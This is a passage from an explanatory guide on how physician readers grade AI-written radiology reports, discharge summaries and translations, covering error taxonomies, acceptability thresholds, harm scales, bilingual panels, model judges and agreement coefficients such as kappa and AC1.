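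## What to ask the readers about errors, acceptability and harm

Even well-blinded readers can reach opposite verdicts on a report if researchers ask them different questions. Take an invented chest X-ray that shows a moderate left pleural effusion and a faint 12 mm nodule, partly hidden behind the right collarbone. The patient has never had an X-ray before. An AI system writes:

> Moderate left pleural effusion, larger than before. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax.

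The system missed the nodule and invented a comparison. A reader might grade the report like this on the main instruments:

| Instrument | Levels | Possible grade |
|---|---|---|
| Error count | Six types of error, each significant or insignificant | One significant omission, one insignificant false comparison |
| Severity of each error | Not actionable, actionable but not urgent, urgent, emergent | Nodule: actionable but not urgent |
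| RADPEER | 1 (agree), 2 (understandable miss) or 3 (should usually be caught); "a" if unlikely to matter clinically, "b" if likely | 2b |
| Acceptability | Unacceptable, major revision, minor revision, acceptable as is | Unacceptable or minor revision, depending on the definition |
| Quality scale | 1 to 5 for each of several qualities | Average of 4.4 |
| Harm | Likelihood and extent, each from 1 to 3 | Likelihood 1, extent 3 |
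| Preference | One report, the other, or neither | Better than a long report that also misses the nodule |

A study could therefore grade the same text as unacceptable, as an understandable miss or as good writing, depending on the instrument it uses. Each grade would be valid, so researchers have to choose the instrument that fits the decision they want to inform.

### Counting errors

*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) lists the six error types from Yu and colleagues' study of archived reports: a false finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that the original report doesn't contain, and an omitted comparison. Separate counts for each type show a developer what to fix, whereas a single total gives a missed nodule the same weight as an invented comparison.

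*FineRadScore* also describes a line-by-line method, in which radiologists delete, rewrite or insert lines until the report is correct, and grade the severity of each error. The number of changed lines shows how much editing a draft needs, and the grades show how serious the errors could be for the patient. Readers can record a missing nodule by inserting a line, which Tanno and colleagues' form didn't allow. But the number of lines depends partly on style. One radiologist might add "No consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax" as a single line and another as three, so counting findings is fairer than counting lines.

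### RADPEER and the understandable miss

The American College of Radiology (ACR) developed RADPEER so that radiologists could check one another's work. A radiologist who reads a new scan also scores the report on the patient's previous scan. The score's number shows how excusable the miss was, and its letter shows whether the miss is likely to matter clinically. ACR's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ* tells practices to review scores of 2b, 3a and 3b internally before submitting them.

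Whether a miss was excusable matters when colleagues review a doctor, but not to the patient with the hidden nodule. A study that counts only 3b scores would leave that nodule out. Lim and colleagues used 3b as their main outcome in Seoul but also published the combined rate for 2b and 3b. On 3b alone, MedGemma did significantly worse than the radiologists. With 2b included, its rate was 27.9 percent and the radiologists' was 30.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. AIRead stayed ahead on both measures.

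"Understandable" is also a poor fit as a standard for software, because software may detect a faint nodule and then miss a large collapsed lung. A safety study should report 2b and 3b separately and give their sum.

RADPEER has no obvious place for an invented comparison, so Lim and colleagues asked about hallucinations separately. They also asked about clarity. Lingshu's reports were rated among the clearest but had the most 3b scores, so a clarity rating can't replace a question about accuracy.

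### Two thresholds for acceptability

Acceptability, like MedVAL-Bench's risk levels, concerns what should happen to the text next, and its levels still need definitions. Lim and colleagues considered a report unacceptable if it had detection errors on abnormalities that call for referral, so the report without the nodule would fail. Readers who consider only the amount of editing would rate the same report as needing minor revision, because it needs just one more sentence and a small deletion. Phadke and colleagues criticize earlier work for counting impressions as acceptable even when they required major changes.

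Researchers then have to decide which levels count as a success. The standard criterion accepts reports usable as they stand or after minor revision, while the stringent criterion accepts only those that need no revision. Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues (2025) used both to test KARA-CXR, a system from Soombit.ai, which also makes AIRead. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, seven thoracic radiologists independently judged the reports without a reference report. This avoided penalizing an AI report for including findings that the original radiologist had left out, but it meant that each reader judged the reports against their own interpretation of the X-ray.

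The X-rays came from 1,539 people in intensive care, an emergency department, health checkups and an outpatient dataset. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) notes that the comparison with radiologists' reports left out intensive care.

An earlier study of another model, *CXR-LLaVA*, used the same four levels and found the opposite pattern:

| Reports | Acceptable as is | After minor revision | Worse |
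|---|---|---|---|
| KARA-CXR | 66.8% | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Radiologists in the same study | 75.7% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| CXR-LLaVA | 51.3% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Radiologists in the same study | 54.0% | 30.0% | 16.0% |

KARA-CXR was level with the radiologists under the standard criterion (88.4 against 89.2 percent) but 9 percentage points behind under the stringent one. CXR-LLaVA was 11 points behind under the standard criterion but only 3 behind under the stringent one. Either team could have made its model look roughly equal to radiologists by publishing only the results for the more favorable criterion. The full distribution shows that, compared with the radiologists' reports, KARA-CXR's more often needed small corrections and CXR-LLaVA's more often had serious faults.

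The right threshold for acceptability depends on how the hospital will use the system. If a radiologist checks every draft, a minor revision may take only a few seconds. If reports go out unchecked, nobody can make that revision, so only reports that need none should count as acceptable. The CXR-LLaVA study nevertheless counted reports that needed minor revision as "successful autonomous reporting".

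Reports that readers find similarly acceptable can also contain different mistakes. KARA-CXR's reports identified 81.2 percent of the X-rays with abnormalities that called for referral, compared with 59.4 percent for the radiologists' reports. But they correctly cleared only 81.0 percent of the other X-rays, compared with 93.6 percent for the radiologists' reports. Although the readers accepted nearly nine in ten of the AI reports, most told Hwang and colleagues in a survey that these reports were not yet reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

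### Quality scales and PDSQI-9

Hospital summaries combine many facts from multiple notes, so researchers often grade several qualities separately. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced PDSQI-9, a nine-item form for grading AI-written summaries. Readers score each summary from 1 to 5 on how accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible and succinct it is, and on how well it cites its sources. If the notes call for interpretation, readers also score how well the summary synthesizes them. The last item is a yes-or-no question about stigmatizing language.

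A panel of nine specialists, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, adapted the form in three rounds from PDQI-9, an older questionnaire for notes written by doctors. They attached a description to most scores, which leaves less room for personal interpretation than a scale from "poor" to "excellent". For thoroughness, a summary with no omissions scores 5, a summary whose only omission is pertinent scores 3, and a summary with more than one pertinent omission scores 1. For accuracy, readers check only whether the summary matches the notes, so it loses no marks for repeating a doctor's mistake.

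Seven trained physicians then completed 779 evaluations of AI-written summaries. Their scores clearly separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because GPT-4o had written the best ones with normal instructions, while smaller models had written the worst ones with instructions that encouraged errors. The form may be less able to separate two good systems, since half of all accuracy scores were the maximum of 5 and no summary received the lowest score for comprehensibility. The physicians agreed more on whether a summary was succinct (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66) than on whether it was accurate (0.39).

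In a statistical analysis, scores for organization, brevity and citations tended to rise and fall together, but accuracy and thoroughness each varied largely on their own. This is a reason not to add the scores up, since a well-organized summary was not necessarily accurate.

### Why averages hide dangerous texts

An average can rank a harmful report above a safer one. On five of the PDSQI-9 items, the report in the opening example that omits the nodule might score 4 for accuracy, 3 for thoroughness and 5 each for organization, clarity and brevity, an average of 4.4. A correct but rambling report might score 5, 5, 3, 4 and 2 on the same items, an average of 3.8. The first report could delay a cancer diagnosis, but it gets the higher average because it is better organized, clearer and shorter.

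Real studies show the same effect on a smaller scale. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of visit notes on PDQI-9. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, even though the AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). With so few notes, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but higher scores for organization more than offset it in the total.

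An average across many texts can hide a few bad ones too. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital graded 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The AI system and the physicians had the same median total, 14 out of 15. But both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5 percent of cases and the AI summary in 85.3 percent. They rejected nine AI summaries. Nine very low scores among 292 barely affect a median, so the difference in trust appeared in the answers to a separate question but not in the median totals.

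### Why harm scales bunch at the bottom

Phadke and colleagues asked their radiologists and oncologists how likely each impression was to harm the patient and how serious the harm could be. Both questions used a three-point scale on which 1 meant little or no harm, and the averages across all groups and versions ranged from 1.01 to 1.21. Most reports are harmless, so readers have few differences to rate, and some readers may assume that a colleague would catch a mistake in time.

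Very different risks can produce an average this close to the minimum. The average is 1.04 if 4 texts in 100 receive a 2 and the rest a 1, but also if 2 texts receive a 3 and the rest a 1. Researchers should therefore publish the number of texts at each level. Phadke and colleagues warn that expert judgment may underestimate rare but serious failures, and they call their low harm grades reassuring but not definitive.

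Studies should also report the likelihood and extent of harm separately. The missed nodule is probably benign, but if it is cancer, the delay could be fatal. Multiplying its likelihood score of 1 by its extent score of 3 gives the same product as for an almost certain but trivial harm.

If readers are asked to assume that nobody corrects an error, they don't have to estimate how carefully the next doctor will check the note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, physicians graded each error in a visit note from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

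### Harm per error and harm per summary

Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, used most of these instruments together. For 100 randomly chosen hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, they compared the narrative part of the physician's discharge summary with a version that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the hospital notes. The 22 blinded readers were 14 hospitalists, 3 primary care doctors and 5 doctors from skilled nursing facilities, where some patients go after discharge.

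Two hospitalists per stay searched both versions for inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, using the full set of notes as the reference standard. They graded the potential harm of each error, and of each summary as a whole, from 0 to 7. A grade of 1 meant mild, passing distress or discomfort, and 4 meant potential for permanent harm. Another physician then merged the errors that both hospitalists had found. The hospitalists and two of the other doctors judged quality and chose a preferred version.

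The readers had no significant preference for either version, and overall quality was similar, at 3.67 out of 5 for the AI summaries and 3.77 for the physicians'. The AI summaries were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. The safety results depended on the unit:

| | AI summaries | Physicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Average harm per error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
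| Average harm per summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Errors graded 4 or higher | 6 | 5 |
| Summaries graded 4 or higher | 1 | 0 |

A typical error was equally harmful in both versions, but the AI summaries had more errors. If one summary has one grade 1 error and another has three, the average harm per error is the same, but the patient whose summary has three errors faces more risk.

The average harm per summary is lower than the average harm per error partly because summaries without errors count as zero in the first average and are left out of the second. The readers also graded each summary as a whole instead of adding up its errors, and a hospitalist who overlooked an error couldn't take it into account.

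The number of errors probably doesn't explain the whole gap in harm grades. The AI summaries had 60 percent more errors, but their overall harm grade was 2.3 times as high. Several errors in one text may worry a reader more than the same errors spread over several texts. Some readers may also have recognized the physicians' summaries, which had more abbreviations and more blanked-out personal details, and judged the AI summaries more severely.

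Williams and colleagues published harm both per error and per summary. They found no difference with one unit and more than twice as much harm with the other, so a team that chose its unit after seeing the data could have reported either result. A study with one main safety outcome therefore has to name its unit beforehand. The summary is the better unit because it is what each patient's next doctor receives. Average harm per error can also fall when a system gets worse. If a summary has one error of grade 4 and a new version of the system adds three errors of grade 1, the average falls from 4 to 1.75.

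A good main outcome would be the share of summaries with at least one error of grade 4 or higher. The San Francisco study was too small to distinguish the AI system from the physicians on that measure, since at most 6 of the AI system's 100 summaries and at most 5 of the physicians' 100 had such an error.

### Asking about omissions separately

Omissions made up 60 percent of the errors in the AI summaries, at 1.75 per summary compared with 0.86 in the physicians' summaries. They also accounted for 10 of the 11 errors graded 4 or higher. Hallucinations were rare in both, at 0.23 per AI summary and 0.31 per physician's summary. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been facts they knew but nobody had written in the notes.

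Newer models show the same pattern. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions per record and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 1.62, compared with 0.68 for physicians. Fabrication rates were nearly identical. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians who commented on AI-written summaries also reported missing information more often than hallucinations, although one summary hallucinated that a patient's moderate narrowing of the aortic valve was severe.

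Readers who check a text sentence by sentence can easily miss an omission, because they have to start from the source to find it. The form should therefore include a separate question, such as "What does the next doctor need to know that this text leaves out?" For a long record, readers could list the essential points, such as new diagnoses, changed drugs and pending test results, before they open the summary. The same list works for every version of the summary.

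The form also needs to define which information is essential, or readers will penalize every sensible omission. PDSQI-9 calls an omission pertinent if the missing information would prompt the doctor to act. For example, if a specialist recommends that the family doctor order a bone density scan, the summary must include that recommendation. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the information is useful but requires no action from the family doctor, so omitting it is less serious.

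### The wording of a preference question

Readers in the study by Williams and colleagues liked the two versions about equally, even though one had 60 percent more errors. A preference reflects everything a reader values, including brevity, and readers may weigh these qualities differently depending on who they imagine will use the text.

This probably explains the reversal in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, where physicians preferred the radiologist's report in 74 percent of evaluations but considered the AI version better for patients in 81 percent. Ten breast radiologists and ten other physicians answered both questions about each of ten mammography and ultrasound reports, which ChatGPT-4 had simplified to about 50 words. In at least 55 percent of evaluations, therefore, the same physician must have preferred the radiologist's report but considered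 the AI version better for patients.

The physicians knew which version came from ChatGPT, which may have shifted both percentages. That knowledge can't easily explain the reversal, because they had it for both questions. Patients who did not know the source preferred the AI version in 63.3 percent of their evaluations, so the physicians were right about what patients would like. But the physicians also considered the AI version potentially misleading in 10.5 percent of evaluations, and patients could hardly have detected this fault from the text.

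Preference questions work better when they specify the report's user and purpose, for example "Which impression would you rather have when planning this patient's treatment?" If asked only "Which report do you prefer?", each reader has to decide who the report is for. For a text meant for patients, researchers can ask physicians which version a patient would understand better, and ask separately whether the text could mislead.

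## Bilingual readers and reports in more than one language

Patients who don't read English need their hospital documents in another language. A hospital can have an AI system translate the English text or write in both languages from the start. Either way, someone has to check a version that many of the hospital's doctors can't read.

### What only a bilingual physician can check

Suppose a doctor's hospital course includes these lines:

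> Rash, possibly caused by amoxicillin. CT could not exclude a small pulmonary embolism. Prednisone 40 mg daily, with a reduction of 10 mg every three days.

And suppose an AI system translates them into Spanish like this:

> Erupción causada por amoxicilina. La TC descartó una pequeña embolia pulmonar. Prednisona 40 mg al día, con reducción a 10 mg cada tres días.

The Spanish is fluent, but every sentence contains an error. The translation omits "possibly", so doctors may withhold penicillins from this patient for years. The original left open whether there was a blood clot in the lung, but in the translation the CT has ruled one out. The prednisone dose is reduced *to* 10 mg instead of *by* 10 mg, because the translation has "a" where it needs "de".

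A physician who reads only English can't check the Spanish text, and one who reads only Spanish would find most of it plausible, since amoxicillin often causes rashes and CT often rules out embolisms. The prednisone instruction might look odd, but the physician couldn't work out the intended dose from the Spanish alone. A translator without medical training can compare the two versions but might take "could not exclude" to mean that the scan found nothing. Even a translator who noticed all three changes couldn't judge how dangerous they were.

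A translator and an English-speaking physician can sometimes do the job together, with the translator listing every difference and the physician grading each one. This works only if the translator also lists differences that seem trivial, such as a changed preposition.

A study also needs bilingual physicians when developers claim that their system writes reports equally well in two languages. If the claim covers only the system's Chinese reports, radiologists who read Chinese are enough.

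### The Spanish hospital courses in MedVAL-Bench

Three bilingual internal medicine residents graded 120 hospital courses translated into Spanish for MedVAL-Bench. Aali and colleagues included the task because American hospitals often adapt hospital courses into instructions for patients, and Spanish is among the most requested languages. According to their description of the dataset's files, it has no expert translations of these texts, so the residents' grades are the only check on the Spanish.

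One published example concerns a woman who received the antibiotic nafcillin while doctors repeatedly drained fluid from under a surgical flap. The Spanish translation leaves "Nafcillin" in English, gives "eritema" (redness of the skin) the wrong grammatical gender and omits that the doctors followed her closely. The resident listed no errors and chose level 1, which fits the form's rule of marking only clinically relevant errors. GPT-4o, used as a judge, mistakenly flagged that "eritema" might not fully convey "erythema", although it is the standard Spanish term.

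Several residents graded the same 15 texts, and their agreement was the highest of the six tasks, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943. The mix of texts probably raised this figure, because alpha compares the disagreement between readers with the disagreement expected by chance, so it rises when the texts differ greatly. The residents put 38.3 percent of all the translations at level 1 and 40.8 percent at level 4, partly because of the planted errors.

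An invented example shows how much the spread of grades affects alpha. Two readers give 12 of 15 texts the same level and differ by one level on the other three. If the 12 texts are split evenly between levels 1 and 4, and the three disagreements are spread across the scale, the version of alpha that treats the levels as equally spaced is about 0.95. If all the grades are at levels 1 and 2, the same number of one-level disagreements gives an alpha of 0.61.

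The agreement score of 0.943 is good evidence that the residents could agree on which translations were harmless and which were dangerous, but weak evidence that they could agree on levels 2 and 3, where the decision to require a review is made. Only 25 of the 120 translations received those levels, so a random sample of 15 would contain about three. Even if the residents never differed by more than one level on the 15 texts, the true rate of larger differences could be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

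High agreement also doesn't rule out errors that all three residents missed. It doesn't show whether they would grade English texts the same way either, because they graded no English outputs in this task.

### Who should grade which language

A study of texts in two languages can assign its readers in three main ways:

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same bilingual readers grade both languages | A strict reader is strict in both | Suitable readers are scarce and may read one language better |
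| Each language has its own panel | Readers work in the language they use with patients | A difference between panels can look like a difference between languages |
| A translator puts everything into one language before grading | One panel can grade all the texts | The translation can add errors or repair them |

A large Rwandan study used translation and had the same readers grade answers in both languages. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected clinical questions from 101 community health workers, who provide basic care in villages. Five AI models and local clinicians answered the questions. Six bilingual clinicians graded the answers to 416 questions in English and to 108 other questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language.

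On a five-point scale, the models that could write usable Kinyarwanda scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. The same panel graded both languages, so a stricter Kinyarwanda panel can't explain the gap. But the questions were different, and the Kinyarwanda set may have been slightly harder, even though the researchers chose the questions at random. A better design would use the same questions in both languages and give each reader only one version of each question, so that nobody grades the second version from memory of the first.

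The translations also added uncertainty. The local clinicians could answer in either language, and GPT-4o translated each answer into the other, so the panel saw some answers only in translation. Rutunda and colleagues had linguists check the translations of the health workers' questions. The linguists left 96 percent of GPT-4o's translations unchanged, compared with 21 percent of an older program's. However, a linguist could still approve a fluent sentence with the wrong clinical meaning.

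*Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how physicians' evaluation of a bilingual system can cover only one of its languages. CBCTRepD writes Chinese and English reports on cone-beam CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images of the teeth and jaws. The paper's main text gives automatic scores for each language but only one set of physicians' grades.

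Those grades may describe only the Chinese reports. In the comparison with human radiologists, the AI reports had a ROUGE-L score of 0.47, which is close to the system's score in the separate Chinese test (0.50) and well above its score in the English one (0.37). The physicians judged 19 percent of the omissions in the AI system's findings to be clinically significant, compared with 69 percent for novice radiologists, but the same may not hold for the English reports. Wu and colleagues concede that they did not fully establish that clinical assessment was equivalent across the languages.

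The automatic scores don't show whether the Chinese or English reports are better. ROUGE-L is higher in Chinese, but BERTScore is higher in English (0.892 against 0.825). Such measures may also split Chinese and English text into different units or use different language models, so a higher score in one language doesn't mean a better report.

### Separating the language from the readers

When each language has its own panel, the grades mix the quality of the texts with the strictness of the readers. In this invented example, an English panel and a Chinese panel grade one AI system's reports from 1 to 5:

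| Reports | English panel | Chinese panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports under test | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Anchor reports with the same content in both languages | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

The Chinese AI reports may score lower because the system writes worse Chinese or because the Chinese panel is stricter. Bilingual physicians have confirmed that the two versions of the anchor reports are equally good, yet the panels' scores for them still differ by 0.4 points. Only about 0.2 points of the original 0.6-point gap therefore probably come from the AI system, assuming that the Chinese panel is equally strict with AI and anchor reports.

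Bilingual physicians who grade reports in both languages can replace the anchors. If several of them give the English reports 0.2 points more on average, their general strictness can't explain the difference, because it affects both averages. They may still notice more faults in the language they read better.

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) had an AI system and 17 practicing audiologists (hearing specialists, though not physicians) hold written consultations with a simulated patient, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English. Two of four blinded audiologists graded each consultation. Three of the four graded in both languages, but the fourth (R3) graded only in Chinese.

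The AI system outscored the human audiologists by 0.91 points out of 5 in English and 1.75 in Chinese. Reader R3 gave 52 of the 120 Chinese grades and scored the AI system 2.34 points higher, the largest lead from any reader. Excluding R3 reduces the Chinese lead to about 1.3 and roughly halves the difference between the languages.

The AI system scored higher in Chinese than in English (4.48 against 4.12), while the human audiologists scored lower (2.72 against 3.21). Uniform strictness by R3 can't explain this alone, because it would lower both averages equally and leave the AI system's lead unchanged. R3 may have been harsh only with weaker consultations, or may have noticed faults in the Chinese that the bilingual readers missed. Li and colleagues say their data can't separate a reader's severity from a native speaker's sensitivity. Different audiologists also held the Chinese and English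 consultations, so the Chinese-speaking group may just have done worse.

R3 was paired with a bilingual reader on every consultation, so the researchers could measure how far R3's grades differed from the bilingual readers' grades on the same texts. To find out why they differed, the researchers would need some texts with planted errors and some with none. If R3 found more of the planted errors but graded the error-free texts like everyone else, sensitivity would be the better explanation. If R3 also gave the error-free texts lower grades, that would suggest severity.

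### Testing the readers' language skills

Many doctors who can interview a patient in Spanish have never written a discharge summary in it. Aali and colleagues call their residents bilingual but don't describe a language test. Existing tests of medical Spanish don't necessarily measure the skills a reader needs. Ortega's *Validity evidence for the physician oral language observation matrix* evaluates a measure of how well medical students speak Spanish with simulated patients. Scores on the measure correlated only modestly with other assessments, such as a checklist from the same encounters (0.32), and Ortega calls for more research on residents and practicing physicians.

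A short test using the kind of text in the study would be more relevant. Candidates could compare 20 translated passages with their sources. Half would contain a changed dose, negation or degree of certainty, and half would be accurate but freely worded. The accurate passages would identify candidates who object to every free translation and would therefore make the AI system look dangerous. For translation work in Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues chose the eight linguists who did best on a test in both directions, and supervisors rechecked a random 10 percent of each linguist's work. A study could recheck a sample of its physicians' work in the same way.

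Readers' clinical competence needs to be checked separately from their language skills. Members of the Rwandan panel had at least three years of clinical experience, which was reasonable for general questions from health workers, but a study of dental CT reports would need dental radiologists.

### Regional usage and the rating form

A translation can be correct in one country and misleading in another. In Spain, "constipado" usually means having a cold, but in much of Latin America it means constipated. Spain writes 2.5 mg as "2,5 mg", while Mexico uses a decimal point. The protocol should therefore state which patients the text is for, and at least one reader should know how those patients use the language. The form should have a separate category for unfamiliar but harmless wording, or readers will count vocabulary from each other's countries as errors.

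Rutunda and colleagues adapted their form with Rwandan stakeholders. It included questions on whether an answer took local customs and resources into account and avoided demographic bias. Even a perfect translation of advice to get a CT the same day could be useless to a village health worker.

If all the readers are bilingual, the simplest solution is to give everyone the form in one language. Separate panels for each language need two versions, and a literal translation can change a question. The Spanish "eventualmente" usually means "possibly", so a question about whether an error could "eventually" cause harm might become one about whether it could possibly cause harm. One translator should translate the form, another should translate it back without seeing the original, and bilingual physicians should compare the results. Bilingual readers can then grade the same texts with randomly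 assigned versions of the form. If one version consistently produces lower grades, its wording needs revision.

### Model judges in Kinyarwanda

Bilingual physicians are hard to find, which makes it tempting to let a language model grade the second language. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on the Rwandan answers. They gave five models the clinicians' form and measured how far each model's expected scores were from the clinicians', first in English and then in Kinyarwanda. A positive number in the table means that the model was further from the clinicians in Kinyarwanda, in points on the five-point scale:

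| Model judge | Change in distance from the clinicians | Its grades in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | +0.24 | More lenient |
| GPT-5 | +0.12 | Harsher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.10 | More lenient |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.05 | Harsher |
| GPT-OSS | −0.13 | Harsher |
| Average of all five | About 0 | Slightly harsher |

Four of the five models did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English, although Gemini's result could be due to chance. The change of language mostly exaggerated existing biases. GPT-5 was already much harsher than the clinicians and became harsher still, while MedGemma and Gemini were already too lenient. GPT-OSS had also been too lenient, so becoming harsher brought it closer to the clinicians. This improvement doesn't show that GPT-OSS processes Kinyarwanda better than English.

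Averaging the five models' scores removed the language effect because their errors partly canceled out. But the average matched the clinicians on only one of the form's 11 criteria. The models also gave nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, but the local clinicians saw problems.

Part of the change could come from the clinicians. All six were general practitioners, and Rutunda and colleagues found that Rwandan general practitioners preferred to answer in English, probably because they had trained in it. If the panel graded less reliably in Kinyarwanda, a model's agreement with the panel could fall without the model getting worse. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle Kinyarwanda better. A team that wants to use a newer model would still need to check it against physicians' grades in Kinyarwanda, because good agreement in English doesn't guarantee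 good agreement in Kinyarwanda.

The evidence from Spanish, which is far more common in training data, is mixed. On the MedVAL-Bench translations, GPT-4o had an F1 score (how well it reproduced the residents' risk levels, where 1 is perfect) of 0.44, compared with 0.55 across all six tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same on the translations (0.55) as overall (0.54). F1 here gives each risk level equal weight, and only 14 translations were at level 2 and 11 at level 3, so a few texts could have noticeably changed either model's translation score.

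## Measuring agreement between readers

The high alpha for the Spanish translations came partly from the mix of texts, as do most agreement figures in this field. Two physicians can have an agreement coefficient of 0.37 on one set of reports and 0.88 on another, even if they agree on the same share of reports in each set. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing which coefficient the researchers used and how widely the grades varied.

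### The common coefficients

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of reports to which two readers give the same grade. But two readers who call nearly every report safe will agree on most of them even if they pick the unsafe ones at random. The other measures correct for this chance agreement in different ways.

| Measure | Formula | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Po | Categories, with no correction for chance |
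| Cohen's kappa | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe = Σ p × q | Two readers, unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × expected share) | Two readers, ordered levels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Do / De | Any number of readers, categories or scales, gaps allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | V(texts) / [V(texts) + V(readers) + V(rest)] | Numerical scores |
| Gwet's AC1 | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe = Σ π × (1 − π) / (K − 1) | Categories, especially when one dominates |

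Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. In Cohen's kappa, p and q are the shares of texts that the first and second reader put in a category. Their product is the probability that both would choose that category if they chose independently, and Σ sums the results over all categories. AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement from π, the average of the two readers' shares for each of the K categories.

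Weighted kappa suits ordered levels, such as MedVAL-Bench's four levels of risk. It gives each pair of ratings a weight that is zero when they match and grows with the distance between them. A disagreement between levels 1 and 4 counts three times as much as one between levels 1 and 2 with linear weights, and nine times as much with quadratic weights.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average disagreement between grades of the same text and De is the average disagreement between any two grades in the set. Researchers choose how to measure disagreement, for example as the squared difference between two scores. Alpha also works when readers grade different subsets of the texts. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for categorical grades from more than two readers.

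The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the texts. The rest comes from some readers being stricter than others and from unexplained disagreement. Some versions leave out the variance between readers, so they ignore consistent differences, such as one reader always scoring a point lower than another.

All of these measures equal 1 when agreement is perfect. Those that correct for chance equal 0 when readers agree only as much as they would by chance, and are negative when readers agree less than that.

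### Two readers and 100 reports

Suppose two readers each call 5 of 100 AI-written reports unsafe, but only 2 reports are on both lists. They agree on those 2 and on 92 that both call safe, so the observed agreement, Po, is 0.94. By chance, both would call a report unsafe with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and safe with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so the expected agreement, Pe, is 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. For AC1, Pe is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.93.

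Now suppose that each reader calls half the reports unsafe and that they still agree on 94:

| | 5 of 100 called unsafe | 50 of 100 called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers say unsafe | 2 | 47 |
| Only one says unsafe | 6 | 6 |
| Both say safe | 92 | 47 |
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Unsafe labels that the other reader shares | 40% | 94% |

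Kappa is lower in the first set because chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement there. The readers could exceed that by at most 9.5 percentage points, and they exceed it by only 3.5.

Researchers sometimes prefer AC1 for such lopsided data because it stays high when agreement is high, but it can also be high when readers have no skill. If two people each label 5 percent of reports unsafe at random, they will agree on about 90.5 percent of reports. Their kappa will be about 0 and their AC1 about 0.90, so the 0.93 in the example is only slightly higher than random labeling would produce.

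The last row of the table is the most useful for safety labels. In the first set, when one reader called a report unsafe, the other agreed only 40 percent of the time. If a hospital had one physician screen the reports, its list of dangerous reports would therefore depend substantially on which physician it chose, despite the 94 percent agreement.

Kappa is also unstable when so few reports are unsafe. If the readers had agreed on 3 unsafe reports instead of 2, kappa would have been 0.58, and if they had agreed on only 1, it would have been 0.16. Researchers should therefore publish the counts behind the coefficient. They also need a sample with enough unsafe reports to learn whether physicians agree on which reports are unsafe, but the kappa from that sample won't apply to ordinary output.

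### When both readers give every text the same label

*TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that writes chest X-ray reports, which a language model then shortens to the abnormal findings. Two radiologists judged 100 of these short versions, and both called every one safe. Agreement was 100 percent, but kappa was undefined because the agreement expected by chance is also 100 percent when both readers always say "safe", so the formula divides zero by zero. Alpha is undefined for the same reason. AC1 would be 1, but that would not show whether the radiologists could agree on an unsafe text, because neither rated any text unsafe.

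The readers unanimously judged all 100 texts safe, but the true rate of unsafe texts could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The first radiologist had also found an immediate risk to the patient in 48 of 100 full reports by the same system. "Safe" therefore probably meant that the short version kept the important findings of the full report, whether or not that report was right about the patient.

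The same two radiologists' other grades show how poorly percentage agreement and kappa can match:

| Task | Agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in reports rearranged by anatomy | 92% | 0.468 | 0.713 |
| Errors in the short versions | 79% | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Risk category of the full reports | 55% | 0.303 | 0.446 |

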